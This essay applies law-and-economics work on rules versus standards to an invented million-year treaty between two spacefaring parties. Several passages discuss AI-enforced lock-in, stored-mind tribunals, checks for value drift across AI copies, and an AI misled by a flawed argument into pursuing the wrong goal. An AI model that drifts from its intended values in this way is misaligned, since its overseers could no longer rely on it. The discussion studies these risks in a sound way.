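# Rules versus Standards in Agreements Meant to Last Millions of Years

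## Two ways to write a promise that must hold for millions of years

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule settles in advance what people may and may not do, so a court only has to establish what happened. A standard names a quality that conduct must have, such as reasonableness, and a court decides afterwards what that quality required. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of how lawmakers should choose between the two, compares a law against driving "in excess of 55 miles per hour" with one against driving "at an excessive speed". A court applying either law needs to know the driver's speed, but under the second it must also judge whether that speed was excessive for the road, weather and traffic at the time. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, defines a rule more abstractly, as a determinate legal result that follows from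 one or more triggering facts.

In economists' terms, a rule gets its content *ex ante*, before the conduct it governs, and a standard gets its content *ex post*, after that conduct. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate matter, though readers easily confuse the two. A schedule of four hundred speed limits, one for each combination of road and weather, is still a rule, because someone set the limits before anyone drove. Timing matters to Kaplow because it changes who bears the costs. Rules typically cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply.

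The parties to a contract or treaty can use a fixed definition or an intent-based clause. A fixed definition is a rule that sets, at signing, exactly what a word covers. An intent-based clause is a standard that requires the tribunal to decide according to what the signatories were trying to achieve. The tribunal is whoever applies the agreement to a dispute, whether a court, a panel or an AI system.

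Most law and economics research on the choice between rules and standards concerns laws and contracts that last years or decades. Some recent writing on advanced AI discusses the same choice for agreements meant to last millions of years, and it is far from obvious that the usual answers still hold over that span.

### The running example

Suppose two parties with rival values are about to settle the nearby stars. The Stewards care above all that no mind suffers. The Builders care about how much they can construct and, left to themselves, would run whatever minds did the work using the fewest resources. Neither would gain enough from conquering the other to justify the losses, so they bargain. The Stewards accept fewer star systems, and in return the Builders accept a limit on the minds they make.

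Their (invented) agreement has two terms. The allotment clause says which star systems belong to which party. The protection clause forbids both parties to create minds that suffer. The parties could write each clause either way:

| | As a fixed definition | As an intent-based clause |
|---|---|---|
| Allotment clause | "Each star in the annexed catalogue belongs, with every body in orbit around it, to the party whose name stands beside its entry." | "Each party owns the star systems that give it the share of resources the signatories meant it to have." |
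| Protection clause | "Neither party may run a mind in which the activity pattern described in the annex lasts longer than one second." | "Neither party may create a mind that suffers, in the sense of suffering that the signatories were trying to prevent." |

On the day of signing, the two versions of a clause would lead to much the same decisions. They lead to different ones when something turns up that none of the negotiators had thought of, such as a planet that drifts away from its star, or a mind so unlike earlier ones that nothing in it matches the pattern in the annex.

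### Why anyone would want such a bargain

The Stewards and the Builders are engaged in moral trade, which *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In Ord's example, Victoria is a vegetarian for the animals' sake, while Paul worries about poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria starts giving 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, and in return Paul gives up meat.

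Victoria and Paul can each walk away at any time, and they check on each other by asking once a year. The Stewards can't walk away in the same sense if they cannot take back the star systems they gave up. Ord regards lack of trust as the major practical obstacle to moral trade, even among friends, and he distinguishes two kinds of trust. Factual trust is confidence that the other side is doing what it promised, and inspections, penalties and money in escrow all help with it. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other side would not have done it anyway. Contract law seems unable to help with this second kind, and Ord thinks a long deal makes the problem worse, because it is harder to predict what someone would do in the distant future without the trade. He finds the problem smallest when the actions take place within about a year. The Stewards could therefore be giving up star systems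 for a restraint that the Builders would have adopted on their own after ten thousand years. This problem is a real argument against very long moral trades, however the promise is worded.

One reason to make the deal so long is that the allotment may be permanent whether or not the parties want it to be. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what happens if star systems are much easier to defend than to seize. Whoever holds a system at the start could then hold it indefinitely, and later trades or gifts would still begin from that first distribution. A party that gives up stars forever will want a promise that lasts as long in return.

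There is also a case for signing early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty about the future. Two parties who don't know which of them will end up rich can both gain if each promises the other a share, but once they know, the richer one has no reason to sign. Forethought's summary of the argument, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, warns that many such deals won't be possible by default. For instance, common law typically does not enforce contracts over future income, so some agreements would have to rely on AI-enabled arbitration and enforcement.

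If that argument is right, the parties would be writing their terms when they know least, and a fixed definition reflects only what its drafters knew at the time.

### Whether anything could keep the promise

Human institutions have a poor record of lasting even for much shorter periods. The Aztec empire lasted about a century, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives both examples and attributes the fall of past states to causes such as invasion, the death of leaders, technologies that favour new values, and revolts by people on whom the state relied. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could remove or weaken each cause. With AGI, the paper claims, people could preserve detailed specifications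 of many different goals without loss, and could build institutions that would competently pursue those goals for at least millions of years and plausibly for trillions. Its examples of such goals include a ban on certain weapons, which resembles the protection clause, and "Always do what some particular group of humans would have wanted", which is an intent-based clause in its most general form.

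The argument starts with storage. A computer can keep several copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value, and the chance that random damage flips a majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. In the forum discussion of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-In*, a commenter named Trammell asked how much extra space a petabyte of data would need to have less than a 1 percent chance of any error over a billion years. Finnveden worked it out from an error rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, with a majority vote once a day:

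- With one copy, a given bit has about a 0.4 percent chance of lasting the billion years.
- With three copies, nearly every bit survives, but the petabyte still picks up something like a million errors.
- With five copies, the whole petabyte survives intact with a probability of about 99.99 percent.

Keeping all five copies at each of five separate sites, to guard against earthquakes and careless deletions, takes 25 times the original space. On the same figures, the chance that an error gets past the five-copy vote anywhere in the petabyte over a million years is roughly one in ten million. The calculation treats errors as independent and assumes a working civilisation that supplies power and replaces old hardware. Trammell wondered whether so much redundancy would weaken a civilisation against its competitors. Finnveden answered that it would take few resources if only a few crucial files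 were stored this way, such as the minds of a few decision-makers.

Preserving a treaty's text is the easy part, and it favours neither rules nor standards. A tribunal cannot learn from a perfect copy of the word "suffering" whether some new kind of mind suffers. Forethought's 2023 paper uses the Bible as an example, since its writers recorded too little of their views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas that later technology created. The proposed remedy is to store minds as well as words. These could be emulations of human brains, if that technology arrives. Otherwise they could be AI systems that, before the institution begins its work, spend a long time discussing with its founders how a concept applies to a wide variety of edge cases. When an unclear case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the stored mind, gives it the relevant information,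 and asks for a judgment. MacAskill, in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, and treating their views as decisive.

A fresh copy has had no time to drift from its original values, but it may have to learn a great deal to understand the case, and that learning might change it. To check for this, the paper suggests that the institution start many copies and give each a different summary of the evidence, with the arguments in a different order. A verdict that depends on the order is suspect. The institution can also show a less-informed copy a faithful summary of what a better-informed copy now wants, and see whether the less-informed copy objects that this breaks a rule it never wanted broken. If the copies still disagree, a cautious institution can choose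 something suboptimal but safe. At the extreme, it could refuse to consider new philosophical ideas, or halt technological progress so that new cases stop arising.

No tribunal like this exists today. A human court asked what the signatories of an old treaty wanted has to infer it from documents. The Stewards and the Builders could consult something much closer to the signatories, which makes an intent-based clause a more serious option over a million years than it would otherwise be. It is harder to say exactly what such a mind should hold fixed as the world changes.

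### The conditions

All this depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Nobody has solved it. Forethought's 2023 paper argues that a stable institution needs only a relatively simple version of the solution, because human-level AI would be enough and because an institution that already dominated the world could ban unaligned rivals and take its time. The second reason requires the institution to have uncontested military and economic dominance, at least at the start. The main outside threat it could not then rule out is an alien civilisation.

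Finnveden and colleagues also make a claim about feasibility and say little about likelihood. Preserving information and preventing disruption "seem solid" to them. They are somewhat less certain about aligning AI and keeping it aligned, because they cannot show that they have excluded every source of drift. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation there could stagnate. An agreement to divide the stars doesn't fit that case, because it needs spacefaring technology, which would require a good deal of change first.

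The Stewards and the Builders are also not a single dominant institution. A reader of MacAskill's summary worried that several undying institutions with conflicting values might keep fighting, with natural selection deciding the outcome. A reply in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that competition among several powers could prevent lasting stability, but gives a non-trivial probability to two other outcomes: the powers agree on a compromise institution, or each makes itself stable behind strong defences. The 2023 paper itself suggests that parties who disagree could jointly design AI systems that embody their bargain, then give those systems enough military force to uphold it. Forethought's 2025 essay extends the idea to "indefinitely-binding AGI-enforced treaties" between countries. Each side would need to verify that all military and law-enforcement AI on both sides was aligned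 with the treaty, which would take much better methods than exist today for reading an AI system's goals from its internal workings. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that this would be new because, although states have sometimes built an enforcer over themselves, as the American states did when they federated, rival powers have never had a global one they could trust with the force needed to bind them. The essay suggests that AI could plausibly fill the role, but concedes that serious questions remain.

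Wei Dai, a commenter in the forum discussion with Finnveden and colleagues, raised an objection that affects how to word a clause. He imagined a civilisation that has committed itself to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument for a more efficient method, but the argument exploits a flaw in the system's reasoning, and the new method actually produces something else. Committing to one specific method would protect against this, but that method may have been flawed from the start. Similarly, a bad argument can corrupt an intent-based clause, while a fixed definition preserves its drafters' mistakes. Finnveden broadly agreed that this is a problem for any civilisation that wants to keep thinking, though he expected that repeating the reasoning under many different conditions would help. Dai also doubted that feasibility was the right question,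 since a feasible method of locking in values could still lose 99 percent of what the future could be worth.

Dai's point about cost seems right, and it applies to treaties as much as to civilisations. Suppose the conditions hold, and the Stewards and the Builders can appoint a tribunal that neither dies nor forgets. They still have to write the agreement, deciding which terms to settle now and which to leave to the tribunal. A badly chosen term could do damage for as long as the tribunal lasts.

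## Kaplow's analysis of when to settle what a law means

Kaplow's 1992 analysis compares the one-time cost of working out a term's content in advance with the recurring cost of leaving that work to a court. If the work is left to a court, people bear a cost every time they need to know what the term requires, with further costs whenever a dispute arises. Kaplow had ordinary laws in mind, and most of his reasoning carries over easily to a treaty. However, several of his conclusions rest on an assumption that does not hold for a treaty that lasts a million years.

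Kaplow's analysis had two main predecessors. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), Ehrlich and Posner argued that lawmakers could choose how precise to make a law by weighing costs against benefits. Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), loosely adapted their list of costs to the rules that government agencies write. His four entries are how far people comply, how often the rule catches the wrong cases or misses the right ones, what the rule costs to write, and what it costs to apply. Diver called generalisations about the best degree of precision "inherently suspect", but he ventured a few. He expected precise wording where people can easily hide a violation, as in overfishing, and flexible wording where a mistake about a single case is very harmful, as with the death penalty. The protection clause fits both descriptions, since the Builders could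 hide a suffering mind and the Stewards would regard each such mind as a disaster.

### Promulgation, choice and enforcement

Kaplow's analysis follows a law through three stages. In the first, someone promulgates it. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), an encyclopedia entry that restates the theory, uses water pollution as an example. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard might simply forbid releasing hazardous substances. The list costs more to write because someone has to find out which substances are dangerous before anyone has released them. A term's promulgation cost is this expense of working out its content in advance.

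In the second stage, people decide what to do. They can act on their best guess about the law or pay for advice. Under the rule, a factory owner needs a chemist to identify what is in the waste. Under the standard, the owner also needs someone to predict how a court would judge the danger, so good advice costs more.

According to Kaplow's entry, legal advice isn't worth buying for everyone. People who would gain little from an activity may give it up without checking whether it is legal, and people who would gain a great deal may risk going ahead without checking. Those in between tend to pay for the information and act on it. Kaplow imagines a complicated set of rules about which routes drivers may use for hazardous cargo. Most drivers rarely or never carry such cargo and will ignore the rules, while the few who carry it regularly will learn them. The rules can therefore provide most of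 their benefit even though few people know them. By the same reasoning, high spending on compliance doesn't prove that a law is too complicated, since it may mean that many people have good reason to learn the details.

In the third stage, an enforcement authority applies the law to something a person has already done. Under a standard, the authority may have to hear much the same evidence on toxicity that a lawmaker would have gathered for a list. However, the authority does this work only if a case comes up, while the lawmaker must do it for every substance on the list, even those nobody ever releases.

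### Who learns the law

A rule and a standard with the same content can still lead to different conduct, because people may find it worthwhile to learn one but not the other. Kaplow distinguishes three cases.

Sometimes people don't learn the law, whether it is a rule or a standard. Someone with half a tin of old paint to throw away will probably not consult a lawyer or read a schedule of chemicals. That person acts on the same guess either way, so the choice affects neither their conduct nor their spending on advice. In such cases, the lawmaker should write a rule only if it saves enough in enforcement to cover the extra cost of promulgating it.

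Sometimes people learn what the law requires whether it is a rule or a standard. A large chemical company, for example, will find out what it may release either way. Conduct is again the same, but now the standard costs more in legal advice as well as in enforcement.

The remaining case is a small workshop that would pay 100 dollars to have someone check a list but would not pay 2,000 dollars for an opinion on what a court might find hazardous. It learns the law only if the law is a rule, so the form of the law changes what it does. Under the rule it handles its waste as the law intends, but under the standard it guesses, and may release something dangerous or pay to dispose of something harmless. The rule also leads it to spend some money on advice that it would not buy under the standard. Kaplow's entry concludes that people have the right incentive to buy this information in the simplest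 setting, where violators pay for all the harm they cause and courts make no predictable errors. The incentive can also be too strong, for example if the information mainly helps people get round the law. The Builders might study the annex to the protection clause to find ways round it.

Kaplow's argument doesn't depend on a case in which people learn only the standard, because advice on a standard costs more than advice on a rule with the same content.

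### The break-even point

In the appendix to his article, Kaplow puts the comparison into algebra. The quantities that matter are:

- *k*, the extra cost of promulgating a rule
- *c*, the extra cost per person of getting advice under a standard
- *e*, the extra cost per case of enforcing a standard
- *n*, the number of people who act under the law
- *p*, the probability that any one of them has an accident that leads to enforcement

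Suppose that everyone learns the law under both forms, and that courts decide each case afresh. Under a standard, all *n* people pay the extra *c* for advice. About *np* of them have accidents, and each accident costs an extra *e* in enforcement. A rule therefore costs more than a standard when

*k* > *nc* + *npe*.

Suppose *k* is 1,000,000, *c* is 50, *e* is 10,000 and *p* is 0.001. For each person who acts, the standard costs an extra 50 in advice and an average of 10 in enforcement, or 60 in total. Dividing 1,000,000 by 60 gives a break-even point of about 16,667 people. The standard is cheaper if fewer people than that will ever act under the law, and the rule is cheaper if more will.

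Of the 60, 50 comes from advice and 10 from court cases. A case costs 200 times as much as a consultation, but only one person in a thousand ends up in court, while all thousand need to know the law. A lawmaker who considered only the court cases would write too few rules.

The same numbers give different break-even points for the other two cases. For the workshops that learn only a rule, let *v* be the average value of their better conduct, minus what they pay to learn the rule, and suppose *v* is 90 per person.

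| Who learns the law | A rule costs more than it saves when | Break-even with the invented numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, under either form | *k* > *npe* | 100,000 people |
| Everyone, under both forms | *k* > *nc* + *npe* | about 16,667 people |
| People learn a rule but not a standard | *k* > *nv* + *npe* | 10,000 people |

The break-even depends on the relative costs of promulgation, advice and enforcement. If the Stewards and the Builders had machines that cut all three costs by a factor of a hundred, the break-even would stay where it was. If the machines cut only the costs of advice and enforcement by that factor, it would rise to about 1.7 million people, and standards would be the better choice much more often.

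The number *n* counts how often the same question comes up, which may be far less than the number of disputes. If a thousand Builder workshops a year each had to ask whether a common type of mind was allowed, the parties would pass the break-even point in the seventeenth year, so they would do well to settle the answer when they signed. A treaty might produce just as many disputes that each depended on unusual facts, such as a planet captured by a passing star or a mind spread over two systems with different owners. Each of those questions has an *n* close to one, so working out all the answers in advance would be a waste.

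### What precedent does to the comparison

The inequality assumes that every court works out what the law means without relying on earlier decisions. In many legal systems, though, a court's decision guides or binds later courts, so it can settle some of what a lawmaker would have specified in a rule. After a court has held that a certain chemical is hazardous, the standard operates much like a rule for that chemical, because later companies can read the decision and later courts can follow it.

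To see the effect on the arithmetic, suppose that it takes *s* lawsuits to settle a question for good. One person in 1/*p* has an accident, so on average *s*/*p* people will have acted by the time of the last of these suits. Each of them pays the extra *c*, and each of the *s* suits costs the extra *e*. From then on the standard costs no more than a rule. If enough people act under the law for those suits to occur, a rule now costs more when

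*k* > *s*(*c*/*p* + *e*).

Once the courts have settled what the standard means, the number of people who act afterwards doesn't affect the comparison. With the invented numbers, a thousand people pay a total of 50,000 for advice before each lawsuit, and the suit itself adds 10,000. If the first suit settles the question, the standard will cost about 60,000 more than a rule would have cost to apply, so it would not be worth spending 1,000,000 on promulgation to avoid that. If it takes 17 suits, the total reaches 1,020,000 and the rule is slightly cheaper.

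So the case for a standard now depends on how quickly courts resolve issues, and they can be very slow. Suppose an issue takes 1,000 suits to resolve, and each suit costs $50,000 more than it would have under a rule. A lawmaker who could have resolved the issue in advance for less than the extra $50 million would have saved money, even without counting what everyone spent on advice in the meantime. Courts can take a long time because parties settle many disputes privately, which leaves no ruling for others to read, and because early rulings may conflict.

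People who act before the first ruling also lack its guidance. Under many laws this only adds expense, but under the protection clause the Builders could run a new kind of mind for years before the tribunal finds that it suffers. The Stewards would consider those years a far greater loss than any legal fee. They might therefore want the tribunal to rule on each new design before anyone runs it. This would make the clause more like a rule without anyone having to write the whole rule at signing.

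Kaplow's definitions allow for this halfway position. His 1997 entry treats the distinction between rules and standards as a matter of degree, which depends on how much of a law's content people know in advance, however the law is worded. If everyone knows that courts will rely on a recent government study to decide which substances are hazardous, a law against releasing "hazardous substances" works almost exactly like a rule incorporating the study. A treaty lawyer who wanted to know whether the protection clause was a rule or a standard would have to read the tribunal's past decisions as well as the treaty.

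### Timing and detail are separate choices

Kaplow thinks the usual complaint about rules, that they are over- and underinclusive, rests on confusing when a law's content is settled with how detailed the law is. An overinclusive rule forbids harmless conduct along with the harmful, and an underinclusive one allows some harmful conduct. Lawyers often treat both faults as built into rules and assume that a standard avoids them because a court can consider everything relevant.

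Diver had already supplied a good illustration. Suppose an official wants pilots to retire when the risk of letting them fly outweighs the cost of replacing them. Diver offers three ways to write this down. One bars anyone who has turned sixty from piloting a commercial airliner, which was the American rule at the time. Another bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident" from flying. The last disqualifies pilots with certain combinations of values in a set of tables covering age, experience, hours in the air, blood pressure, eyesight and many other variables.

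People who compare rules with standards usually have in mind something like the age limit and the unreasonable-risk test. These differ in timing, but they also differ in detail, so the comparison cannot show which difference is responsible for the result. The tables make it possible to separate the two:

| | Few distinctions | Many distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Officials settle the content before the flight | Nobody may fly after a sixtieth birthday | Nobody may fly whose figures fall in a disqualifying part of the tables |
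| A court settles the content after the flight | Nobody may pose an unreasonable risk, and the court looks at little besides age | Nobody may pose an unreasonable risk, and the court weighs health, skill and experience |

The age limit grounds a great many safe pilots and may let some dangerous ones keep flying, because it uses only one fact about each pilot. The tables are just as much a rule, but they might separate safe pilots from dangerous ones quite accurately. A court that applied the unreasonable-risk test by looking only at the pilot's age would make the same mistakes as the age limit. Diver himself notes that everyone concerned might come to understand "unreasonable risk" as "older than 60", which would make the two versions equally clear.

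Standards seem more accurate than rules only if courts are willing to spend almost any amount on each case, an assumption Kaplow calls irrational and implausible. In a negligence suit over a modest sum, nobody commissions a stack of expert studies, and the judge doesn't spend weeks considering every possibility. Tax codes and many safety regulations draw far more distinctions than a jury would if asked what a fair tax or a safe factory was. Diver adds that vague wording also leads to errors, because the people who apply it may misread it. Replacing a vague law with a precise one may reduce these errors of misapplication but increase errors of misspecification, which are made by the law's drafters.

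Kaplow seems right about this, but his own cost comparison suggests why the complaint is so common. A drafter has to work out every distinction in a rule, including the ones that will never matter, while a court applying a standard works out only those that a case brings up. It therefore makes sense for drafters to leave out rare situations, so real rules often do give bad results in them. A longer list would fix this, but it may well take more work than it is worth, and then the lawmaker has reason to prefer a standard or to accept the mistakes.

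Detail also has drawbacks unrelated to timing. Diver judges a law by its transparency (whether its words have a clear and accepted meaning), accessibility (whether people can apply it without too much effort) and congruence (whether it produces the results its author wanted). The age limit does very well on transparency and badly on congruence. The tables may do well on both but are hard to use. Diver tries to fix the age limit by letting unusually fit pilots continue past sixty, but then he has to define "fit". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while an exemption for anyone who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying.

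Kaplow's entry adds that detail in the written law improves conduct only if courts will apply it. If an annex to the protection clause distinguished ten thousand patterns of activity, and the tribunal could not reliably tell them apart, the Builders would have no reason to learn the differences. Finer distinctions can also make disputes harder to settle out of court, because the result may depend on a fact that only one side knows. The Builders would know much more than the Stewards about what happens inside the hardware of their own minds.

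Diver sketches an experiment that could measure all three qualities. Researchers would give a sample of people hypothetical cases and ask them to apply the law. Agreement among their answers would measure transparency, the time they took would measure accessibility, and how closely their answers matched the ones the lawmaker wanted would measure congruence. Diver regards these measures as expensive stand-ins for what we care about, but the Stewards and the Builders might well think the expense worthwhile before signing something permanent. They could test every draft on every kind of mind they knew about. For kinds of mind nobody had yet imagined, they could still measure how far the readers agreed, but they would have no desired answers to compare with theirs.

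### Conditions that change, and contracts with gaps

Many lawyers favour standards for long-lasting laws because a standard seems easier to keep current. When cars get better brakes, a legislature has to amend the speed limit, but a court applying a standard can take the brakes into account when deciding whether a speed was excessive. Amending a rule takes time and money, and Diver notes that the old rule keeps causing losses until it is amended. Amendment would be even harder for the Stewards and the Builders if either could veto it.

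Kaplow discusses and qualifies this view in his 1992 article. A court can apply a standard using present understandings or those of the people who adopted it, and only present understandings keep the law current. If a tribunal decided what counts as suffering by what the signatories believed when they signed, it would still be applying a standard, but the standard's content would be as old as any definition in the annex.

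Freedom to adapt also gives people something to argue about. If a party can win by persuading the court that conditions have changed, it will try whenever the stakes are high enough, and the other side will have to answer. Everyone else will need advice on whether such an argument is likely to succeed. This raises both *c* and *e* in the model. If both double, the standard costs 120 more per person than the rule, and the break-even falls from about 16,667 people to about 8,333. A standard might therefore produce better results than a rule in the few cases where something important has changed, but still be the worse choice because of all the cases where someone only claims it has.

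Kaplow's main examples are laws that discourage people from harming others. He separately discusses background contract law, which supplies terms for whatever a contract leaves out. Parties who dislike those terms can usually write their own, so he also counts the cost of drafting around the law. A clear background rule that suits most contracts saves thousands of parties from writing the same clause. If the rule is vague, parties must either predict how a court would fill the gap or fill it themselves. In his later entry, Kaplow observes that private parties face the same choice in their own contracts, where they can specify each contingency fairly completely or leave the wording open.

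The Stewards and the Builders have no background law unless they write some. If the treaty doesn't say who owns a planet that has drifted away from its star, the tribunal will have no default rule to apply. It will have to decide after the planet has drifted, without even a stated purpose to guide it. Leaving the point out therefore amounts to adopting a particularly vague standard.

Two parties to a treaty, unlike a legislature, also pay all the costs themselves. A legislature can save time by passing a vague statute and leaving citizens to pay for lawyers. Treaty parties pay for the drafting now and for the advice and disputes later, so together they have good reason to minimize the total. Their negotiators still have to deal with each party's preference that the other pay.

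Kaplow's entry includes another qualification that affects the allotment clause. Most of his analysis concerns laws that influence people before any court is involved, but some decisions, such as granting a licence or ordering a factory to stop polluting, directly control what happens afterwards. In those cases an accurate decision is worth more, and it may matter less whether people could have learned the law in advance. Diver found that agencies write less transparent standards for licences than for prohibitions. He attributes this partly to the complexity of licensing decisions, which require the agency to predict, for example, the effects of letting a new competitor into a market.

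Awarding a drifting planet to one party is a decision of this kind, and the award might stand for a million years. Unless one of the parties can move planets, their earlier conduct had little to do with the drift. So the benefit in Kaplow's third case, where people learn a rule and behave better as a result, is smaller for questions like this one than for the protection clause, which exists to influence what the Builders do.

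### The assumption that fails over a million years

Kaplow's basic comparison assumes that the right content of a law is the same *ex ante* and *ex post*, so a lawmaker who spends enough on research in advance reaches the answer that a well-informed court would reach later. Rules and standards then differ only in what it costs to find that answer and in how many people know it when they act. The assumption is a sensible way to isolate the effect of timing, and it is roughly true for many ordinary laws. For example, the dangers of a common chemical don't change much in twenty years, and a legislature can correct its list of dangerous chemicals if new evidence appears.

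Over a million years, the assumption can fail because the world changes. An activity pattern that reliably accompanied suffering in every mind known at signing might indicate nothing about suffering in a mind built on other principles. The assumption can also fail because knowledge improves. The signatories might be wrong about suffering from the start, and their successors might discover the mistake. The model assigns promulgation a cost *k*, but in both cases the protection clause needs some content that the drafters could not have obtained at signing, however much they spent.

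Kaplow's conclusion about frequency is the least reliable over very long periods. If the thousand workshops a year kept asking about the same type of mind for a million years, and a tribunal decided each case afresh, there would be a billion uses. A standard would then cost an extra 60 billion, compared with 1,000,000 for promulgating a rule. Taken literally, Kaplow's inequality favours fixed definitions more strongly the longer a treaty lasts. But once a definition has stopped serving its purpose, using it more also produces more wrong results. The comparison then needs a term for the cost of those results, which could easily outweigh everything else over a long enough period.

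Rules' advantage in the third case depends on the same assumption, because learning and obeying a rule improves people's conduct only if the rule requires the right thing. Diver says of the age limit that better compliance and less litigation are counterproductive if the rule induces the wrong result. The Builders might scrupulously follow an outdated annex and go on creating minds that suffer, with no dispute reaching the tribunal. If the clause had been vague, some of them might have been cautious and asked what it required.

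Kaplow's answer to the complaint about over- and underinclusive rules becomes weaker too. He is right that a detailed enough rule can match a detailed standard, as long as its drafters can name the distinctions that will matter. The officials who wrote Diver's tables would know that eyesight and blood pressure were relevant. But nobody drafting the protection clause could list the relevant properties of minds that will first exist in 400,000 years, so for those minds timing does limit how accurate the law can be, however detailed the drafters make it.

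Precedent helps only partly, because a ruling is itself a definition, just written later. A decision from the year 10,000 draws on more knowledge than the original treaty did, but by the year 900,000 it will be nearly as old as the treaty. If the tribunal may overrule its earlier decisions, people have to pay again for advice on whether it will, and the standard loses some of the savings that followed the first suit.

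Other parts of the analysis don't need the assumption. Under a standard, people still have to predict the tribunal's judgment and the tribunal has to make it, so the extra costs of advice and enforcement remain. How detailed to make a law is still a separate choice from when to settle its meaning, even if ignorance of the future limits how much useful detail a drafter can supply. The tribunal must also still decide whose understanding to apply.

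The assumption also holds better for some terms than for others. When the treaty's catalogue gives a star to the Stewards, the agreement itself makes them its owners, so no later discovery could show that the star had belonged to the Builders. Scientists might later find that the bargain was lopsided, but if the parties wanted a final division, they knew everything they needed when they wrote it. The annex to the protection clause, however, makes a claim about which minds suffer, and that claim could already be false when the parties sign.

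## What precise and vague terms cost the parties who negotiate them

Kaplow's lawmaker writes one law for thousands of strangers, whereas the Stewards and the Builders are writing terms for themselves, and either can refuse to sign. In *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, Scott and Triantis (2006) apply the analysis of rules and standards to bargains of this kind. They start by noting that in a database of 24,965 contracts, about 17 percent contained a "best efforts" term and 53 percent a "reasonable" one. Economists had predicted that parties would avoid vague terms such as "best efforts", because a court cannot cheaply establish how hard someone tried.

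They explain that parties can pay for a contract at the front end, before signing, or at the back end, when they enforce it. At the front end, they try to foresee what might happen, work out what each side should do in each case, bargain over the gains and draft the terms. At the back end, they pay for enforcement, but by then they know which case has arisen. As in Kaplow's model, precise terms cost more early and vague terms cost more late, so sensible parties look for the mix that most improves their conduct for the total they spend.

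### Choosing the proxies

Courts decide whether a promise was kept by hearing evidence afterwards from witnesses who want to win. If a contract calls for a widget weighing ten pounds, the court may have to choose between the seller's witness, who weighed it before delivery, and the buyer's, who weighed it the next day. If the contract calls for a widget of "merchantable quality", the court must also decide whether weight matters, and how much compared with the widget's other features.

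In this example the weight is a proxy, a measurable fact that stands in for what the parties care about. The economist Oliver Hart gave an example from his own contract with Oxford University Press. Neither he nor the publisher could have proved in court how good his book was, so his royalties depended on sales. Scott and Triantis see the choice between precise and vague wording as a choice about who picks the proxies and when. In the protection clause, the parties decide at signing to use the activity pattern in the annex as a proxy for suffering. If they write only "suffers", the tribunal has to find a proxy itself.

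In *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing* (1978), a court had to decide what a vague term required. Falstaff had bought most of the distribution network of another brewer, Ballantine, and part of the price was a royalty of 50 cents on every barrel sold over six years. Because it owed the royalty on each barrel, Falstaff had a reason to sell less beer than the seller wanted, so the contract required it to use its "best efforts" to keep sales high. When the seller sued, the judge needed a benchmark for what best efforts would have achieved, and he chose the sales of Rheingold and Schaefer, two brewers of roughly similar size in roughly the same area. The vague term had saved both sides the expense of devising a benchmark when they signed, but they later had to pay lawyers to argue about one.

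Many franchise contracts do the same in advance by requiring each outlet to keep its sales close to those of comparable outlets, so a later dispute is mostly about sales figures.

### Whether the parties or the tribunal will choose better

After the event, the parties usually have the best information about a dispute, but by then each wants whichever proxy wins its case. The choice of proxy therefore falls either to the parties at signing, who know their own business and both gain from a good proxy, or to the court later, which knows how things turned out. Scott and Triantis expect precise terms where the parties' private knowledge matters most, and vague ones where the best proxy depends heavily on later events.

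Eastern Air Lines and Gulf Oil signed a contract that tied the price of jet fuel to a published price for one kind of crude oil. Its drafters could not foresee that, after the oil crisis of the 1970s, government regulation would cause the published price to stop following the market. A court declined to pick a replacement because no term in the contract required it to.

Hindsight improves conduct under the protection clause only if the uncertainty clears up before someone has to act. Suppose the Builders must decide today whether to run a new kind of mind, and the science that would show whether it suffers arrives five hundred years later. The tribunal will eventually know the right answer, but the Builders have to guess it. A vague clause should therefore work fairly well for minds that people understand before running them, and badly for minds that people understand only afterwards.

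Vagueness has one advantage even then. Scott and Triantis use an example from baseball. Clubs rarely pay by the home run, because a player might then swing for one when the team needs something else. Bonuses for making the All-Star team depend on a broader judgment, so they distort his play less. Similarly, builders who know that the tribunal will look for one activity pattern can concentrate on removing it. If they can't tell which measure it will use, their easiest plan may be to avoid suffering, if all the likely measures track suffering reasonably well.

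Nor does the tribunal have to be very accurate. In another of the article's examples, a buyer values a product at $1,000 with a premium finish and $600 with an ordinary one. The premium version costs the seller $700 to make and the ordinary one $500, so the better finish adds $200 to the joint gain. The contract sets damages of $400 for using the ordinary finish. If *p* is the probability that the court finds against a seller who cheated, and *q* the probability that it wrongly finds against one who didn't, the seller will keep the promise when

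400 × (*p* − *q*) > 200.

A court that catches 75 percent of cheats is therefore good enough if it wrongly condemns fewer than 25 percent of honest sellers. The term is still worth having if a trial costs the two sides $100 in total, because it produces a gain of $200. By the same formula, a vague clause is useless if the tribunal finds against harmless minds as often as against suffering ones, because *p* then equals *q* and no penalty, however large, gives the Builders a reason to make the harmless kind.

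### Burdens and standards of proof

Parties can also make their disputes less expensive to resolve by changing the procedure, which lets them rely more on vague terms. For example, they can change the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, or the standard of proof, which determines how convincing the evidence must be.

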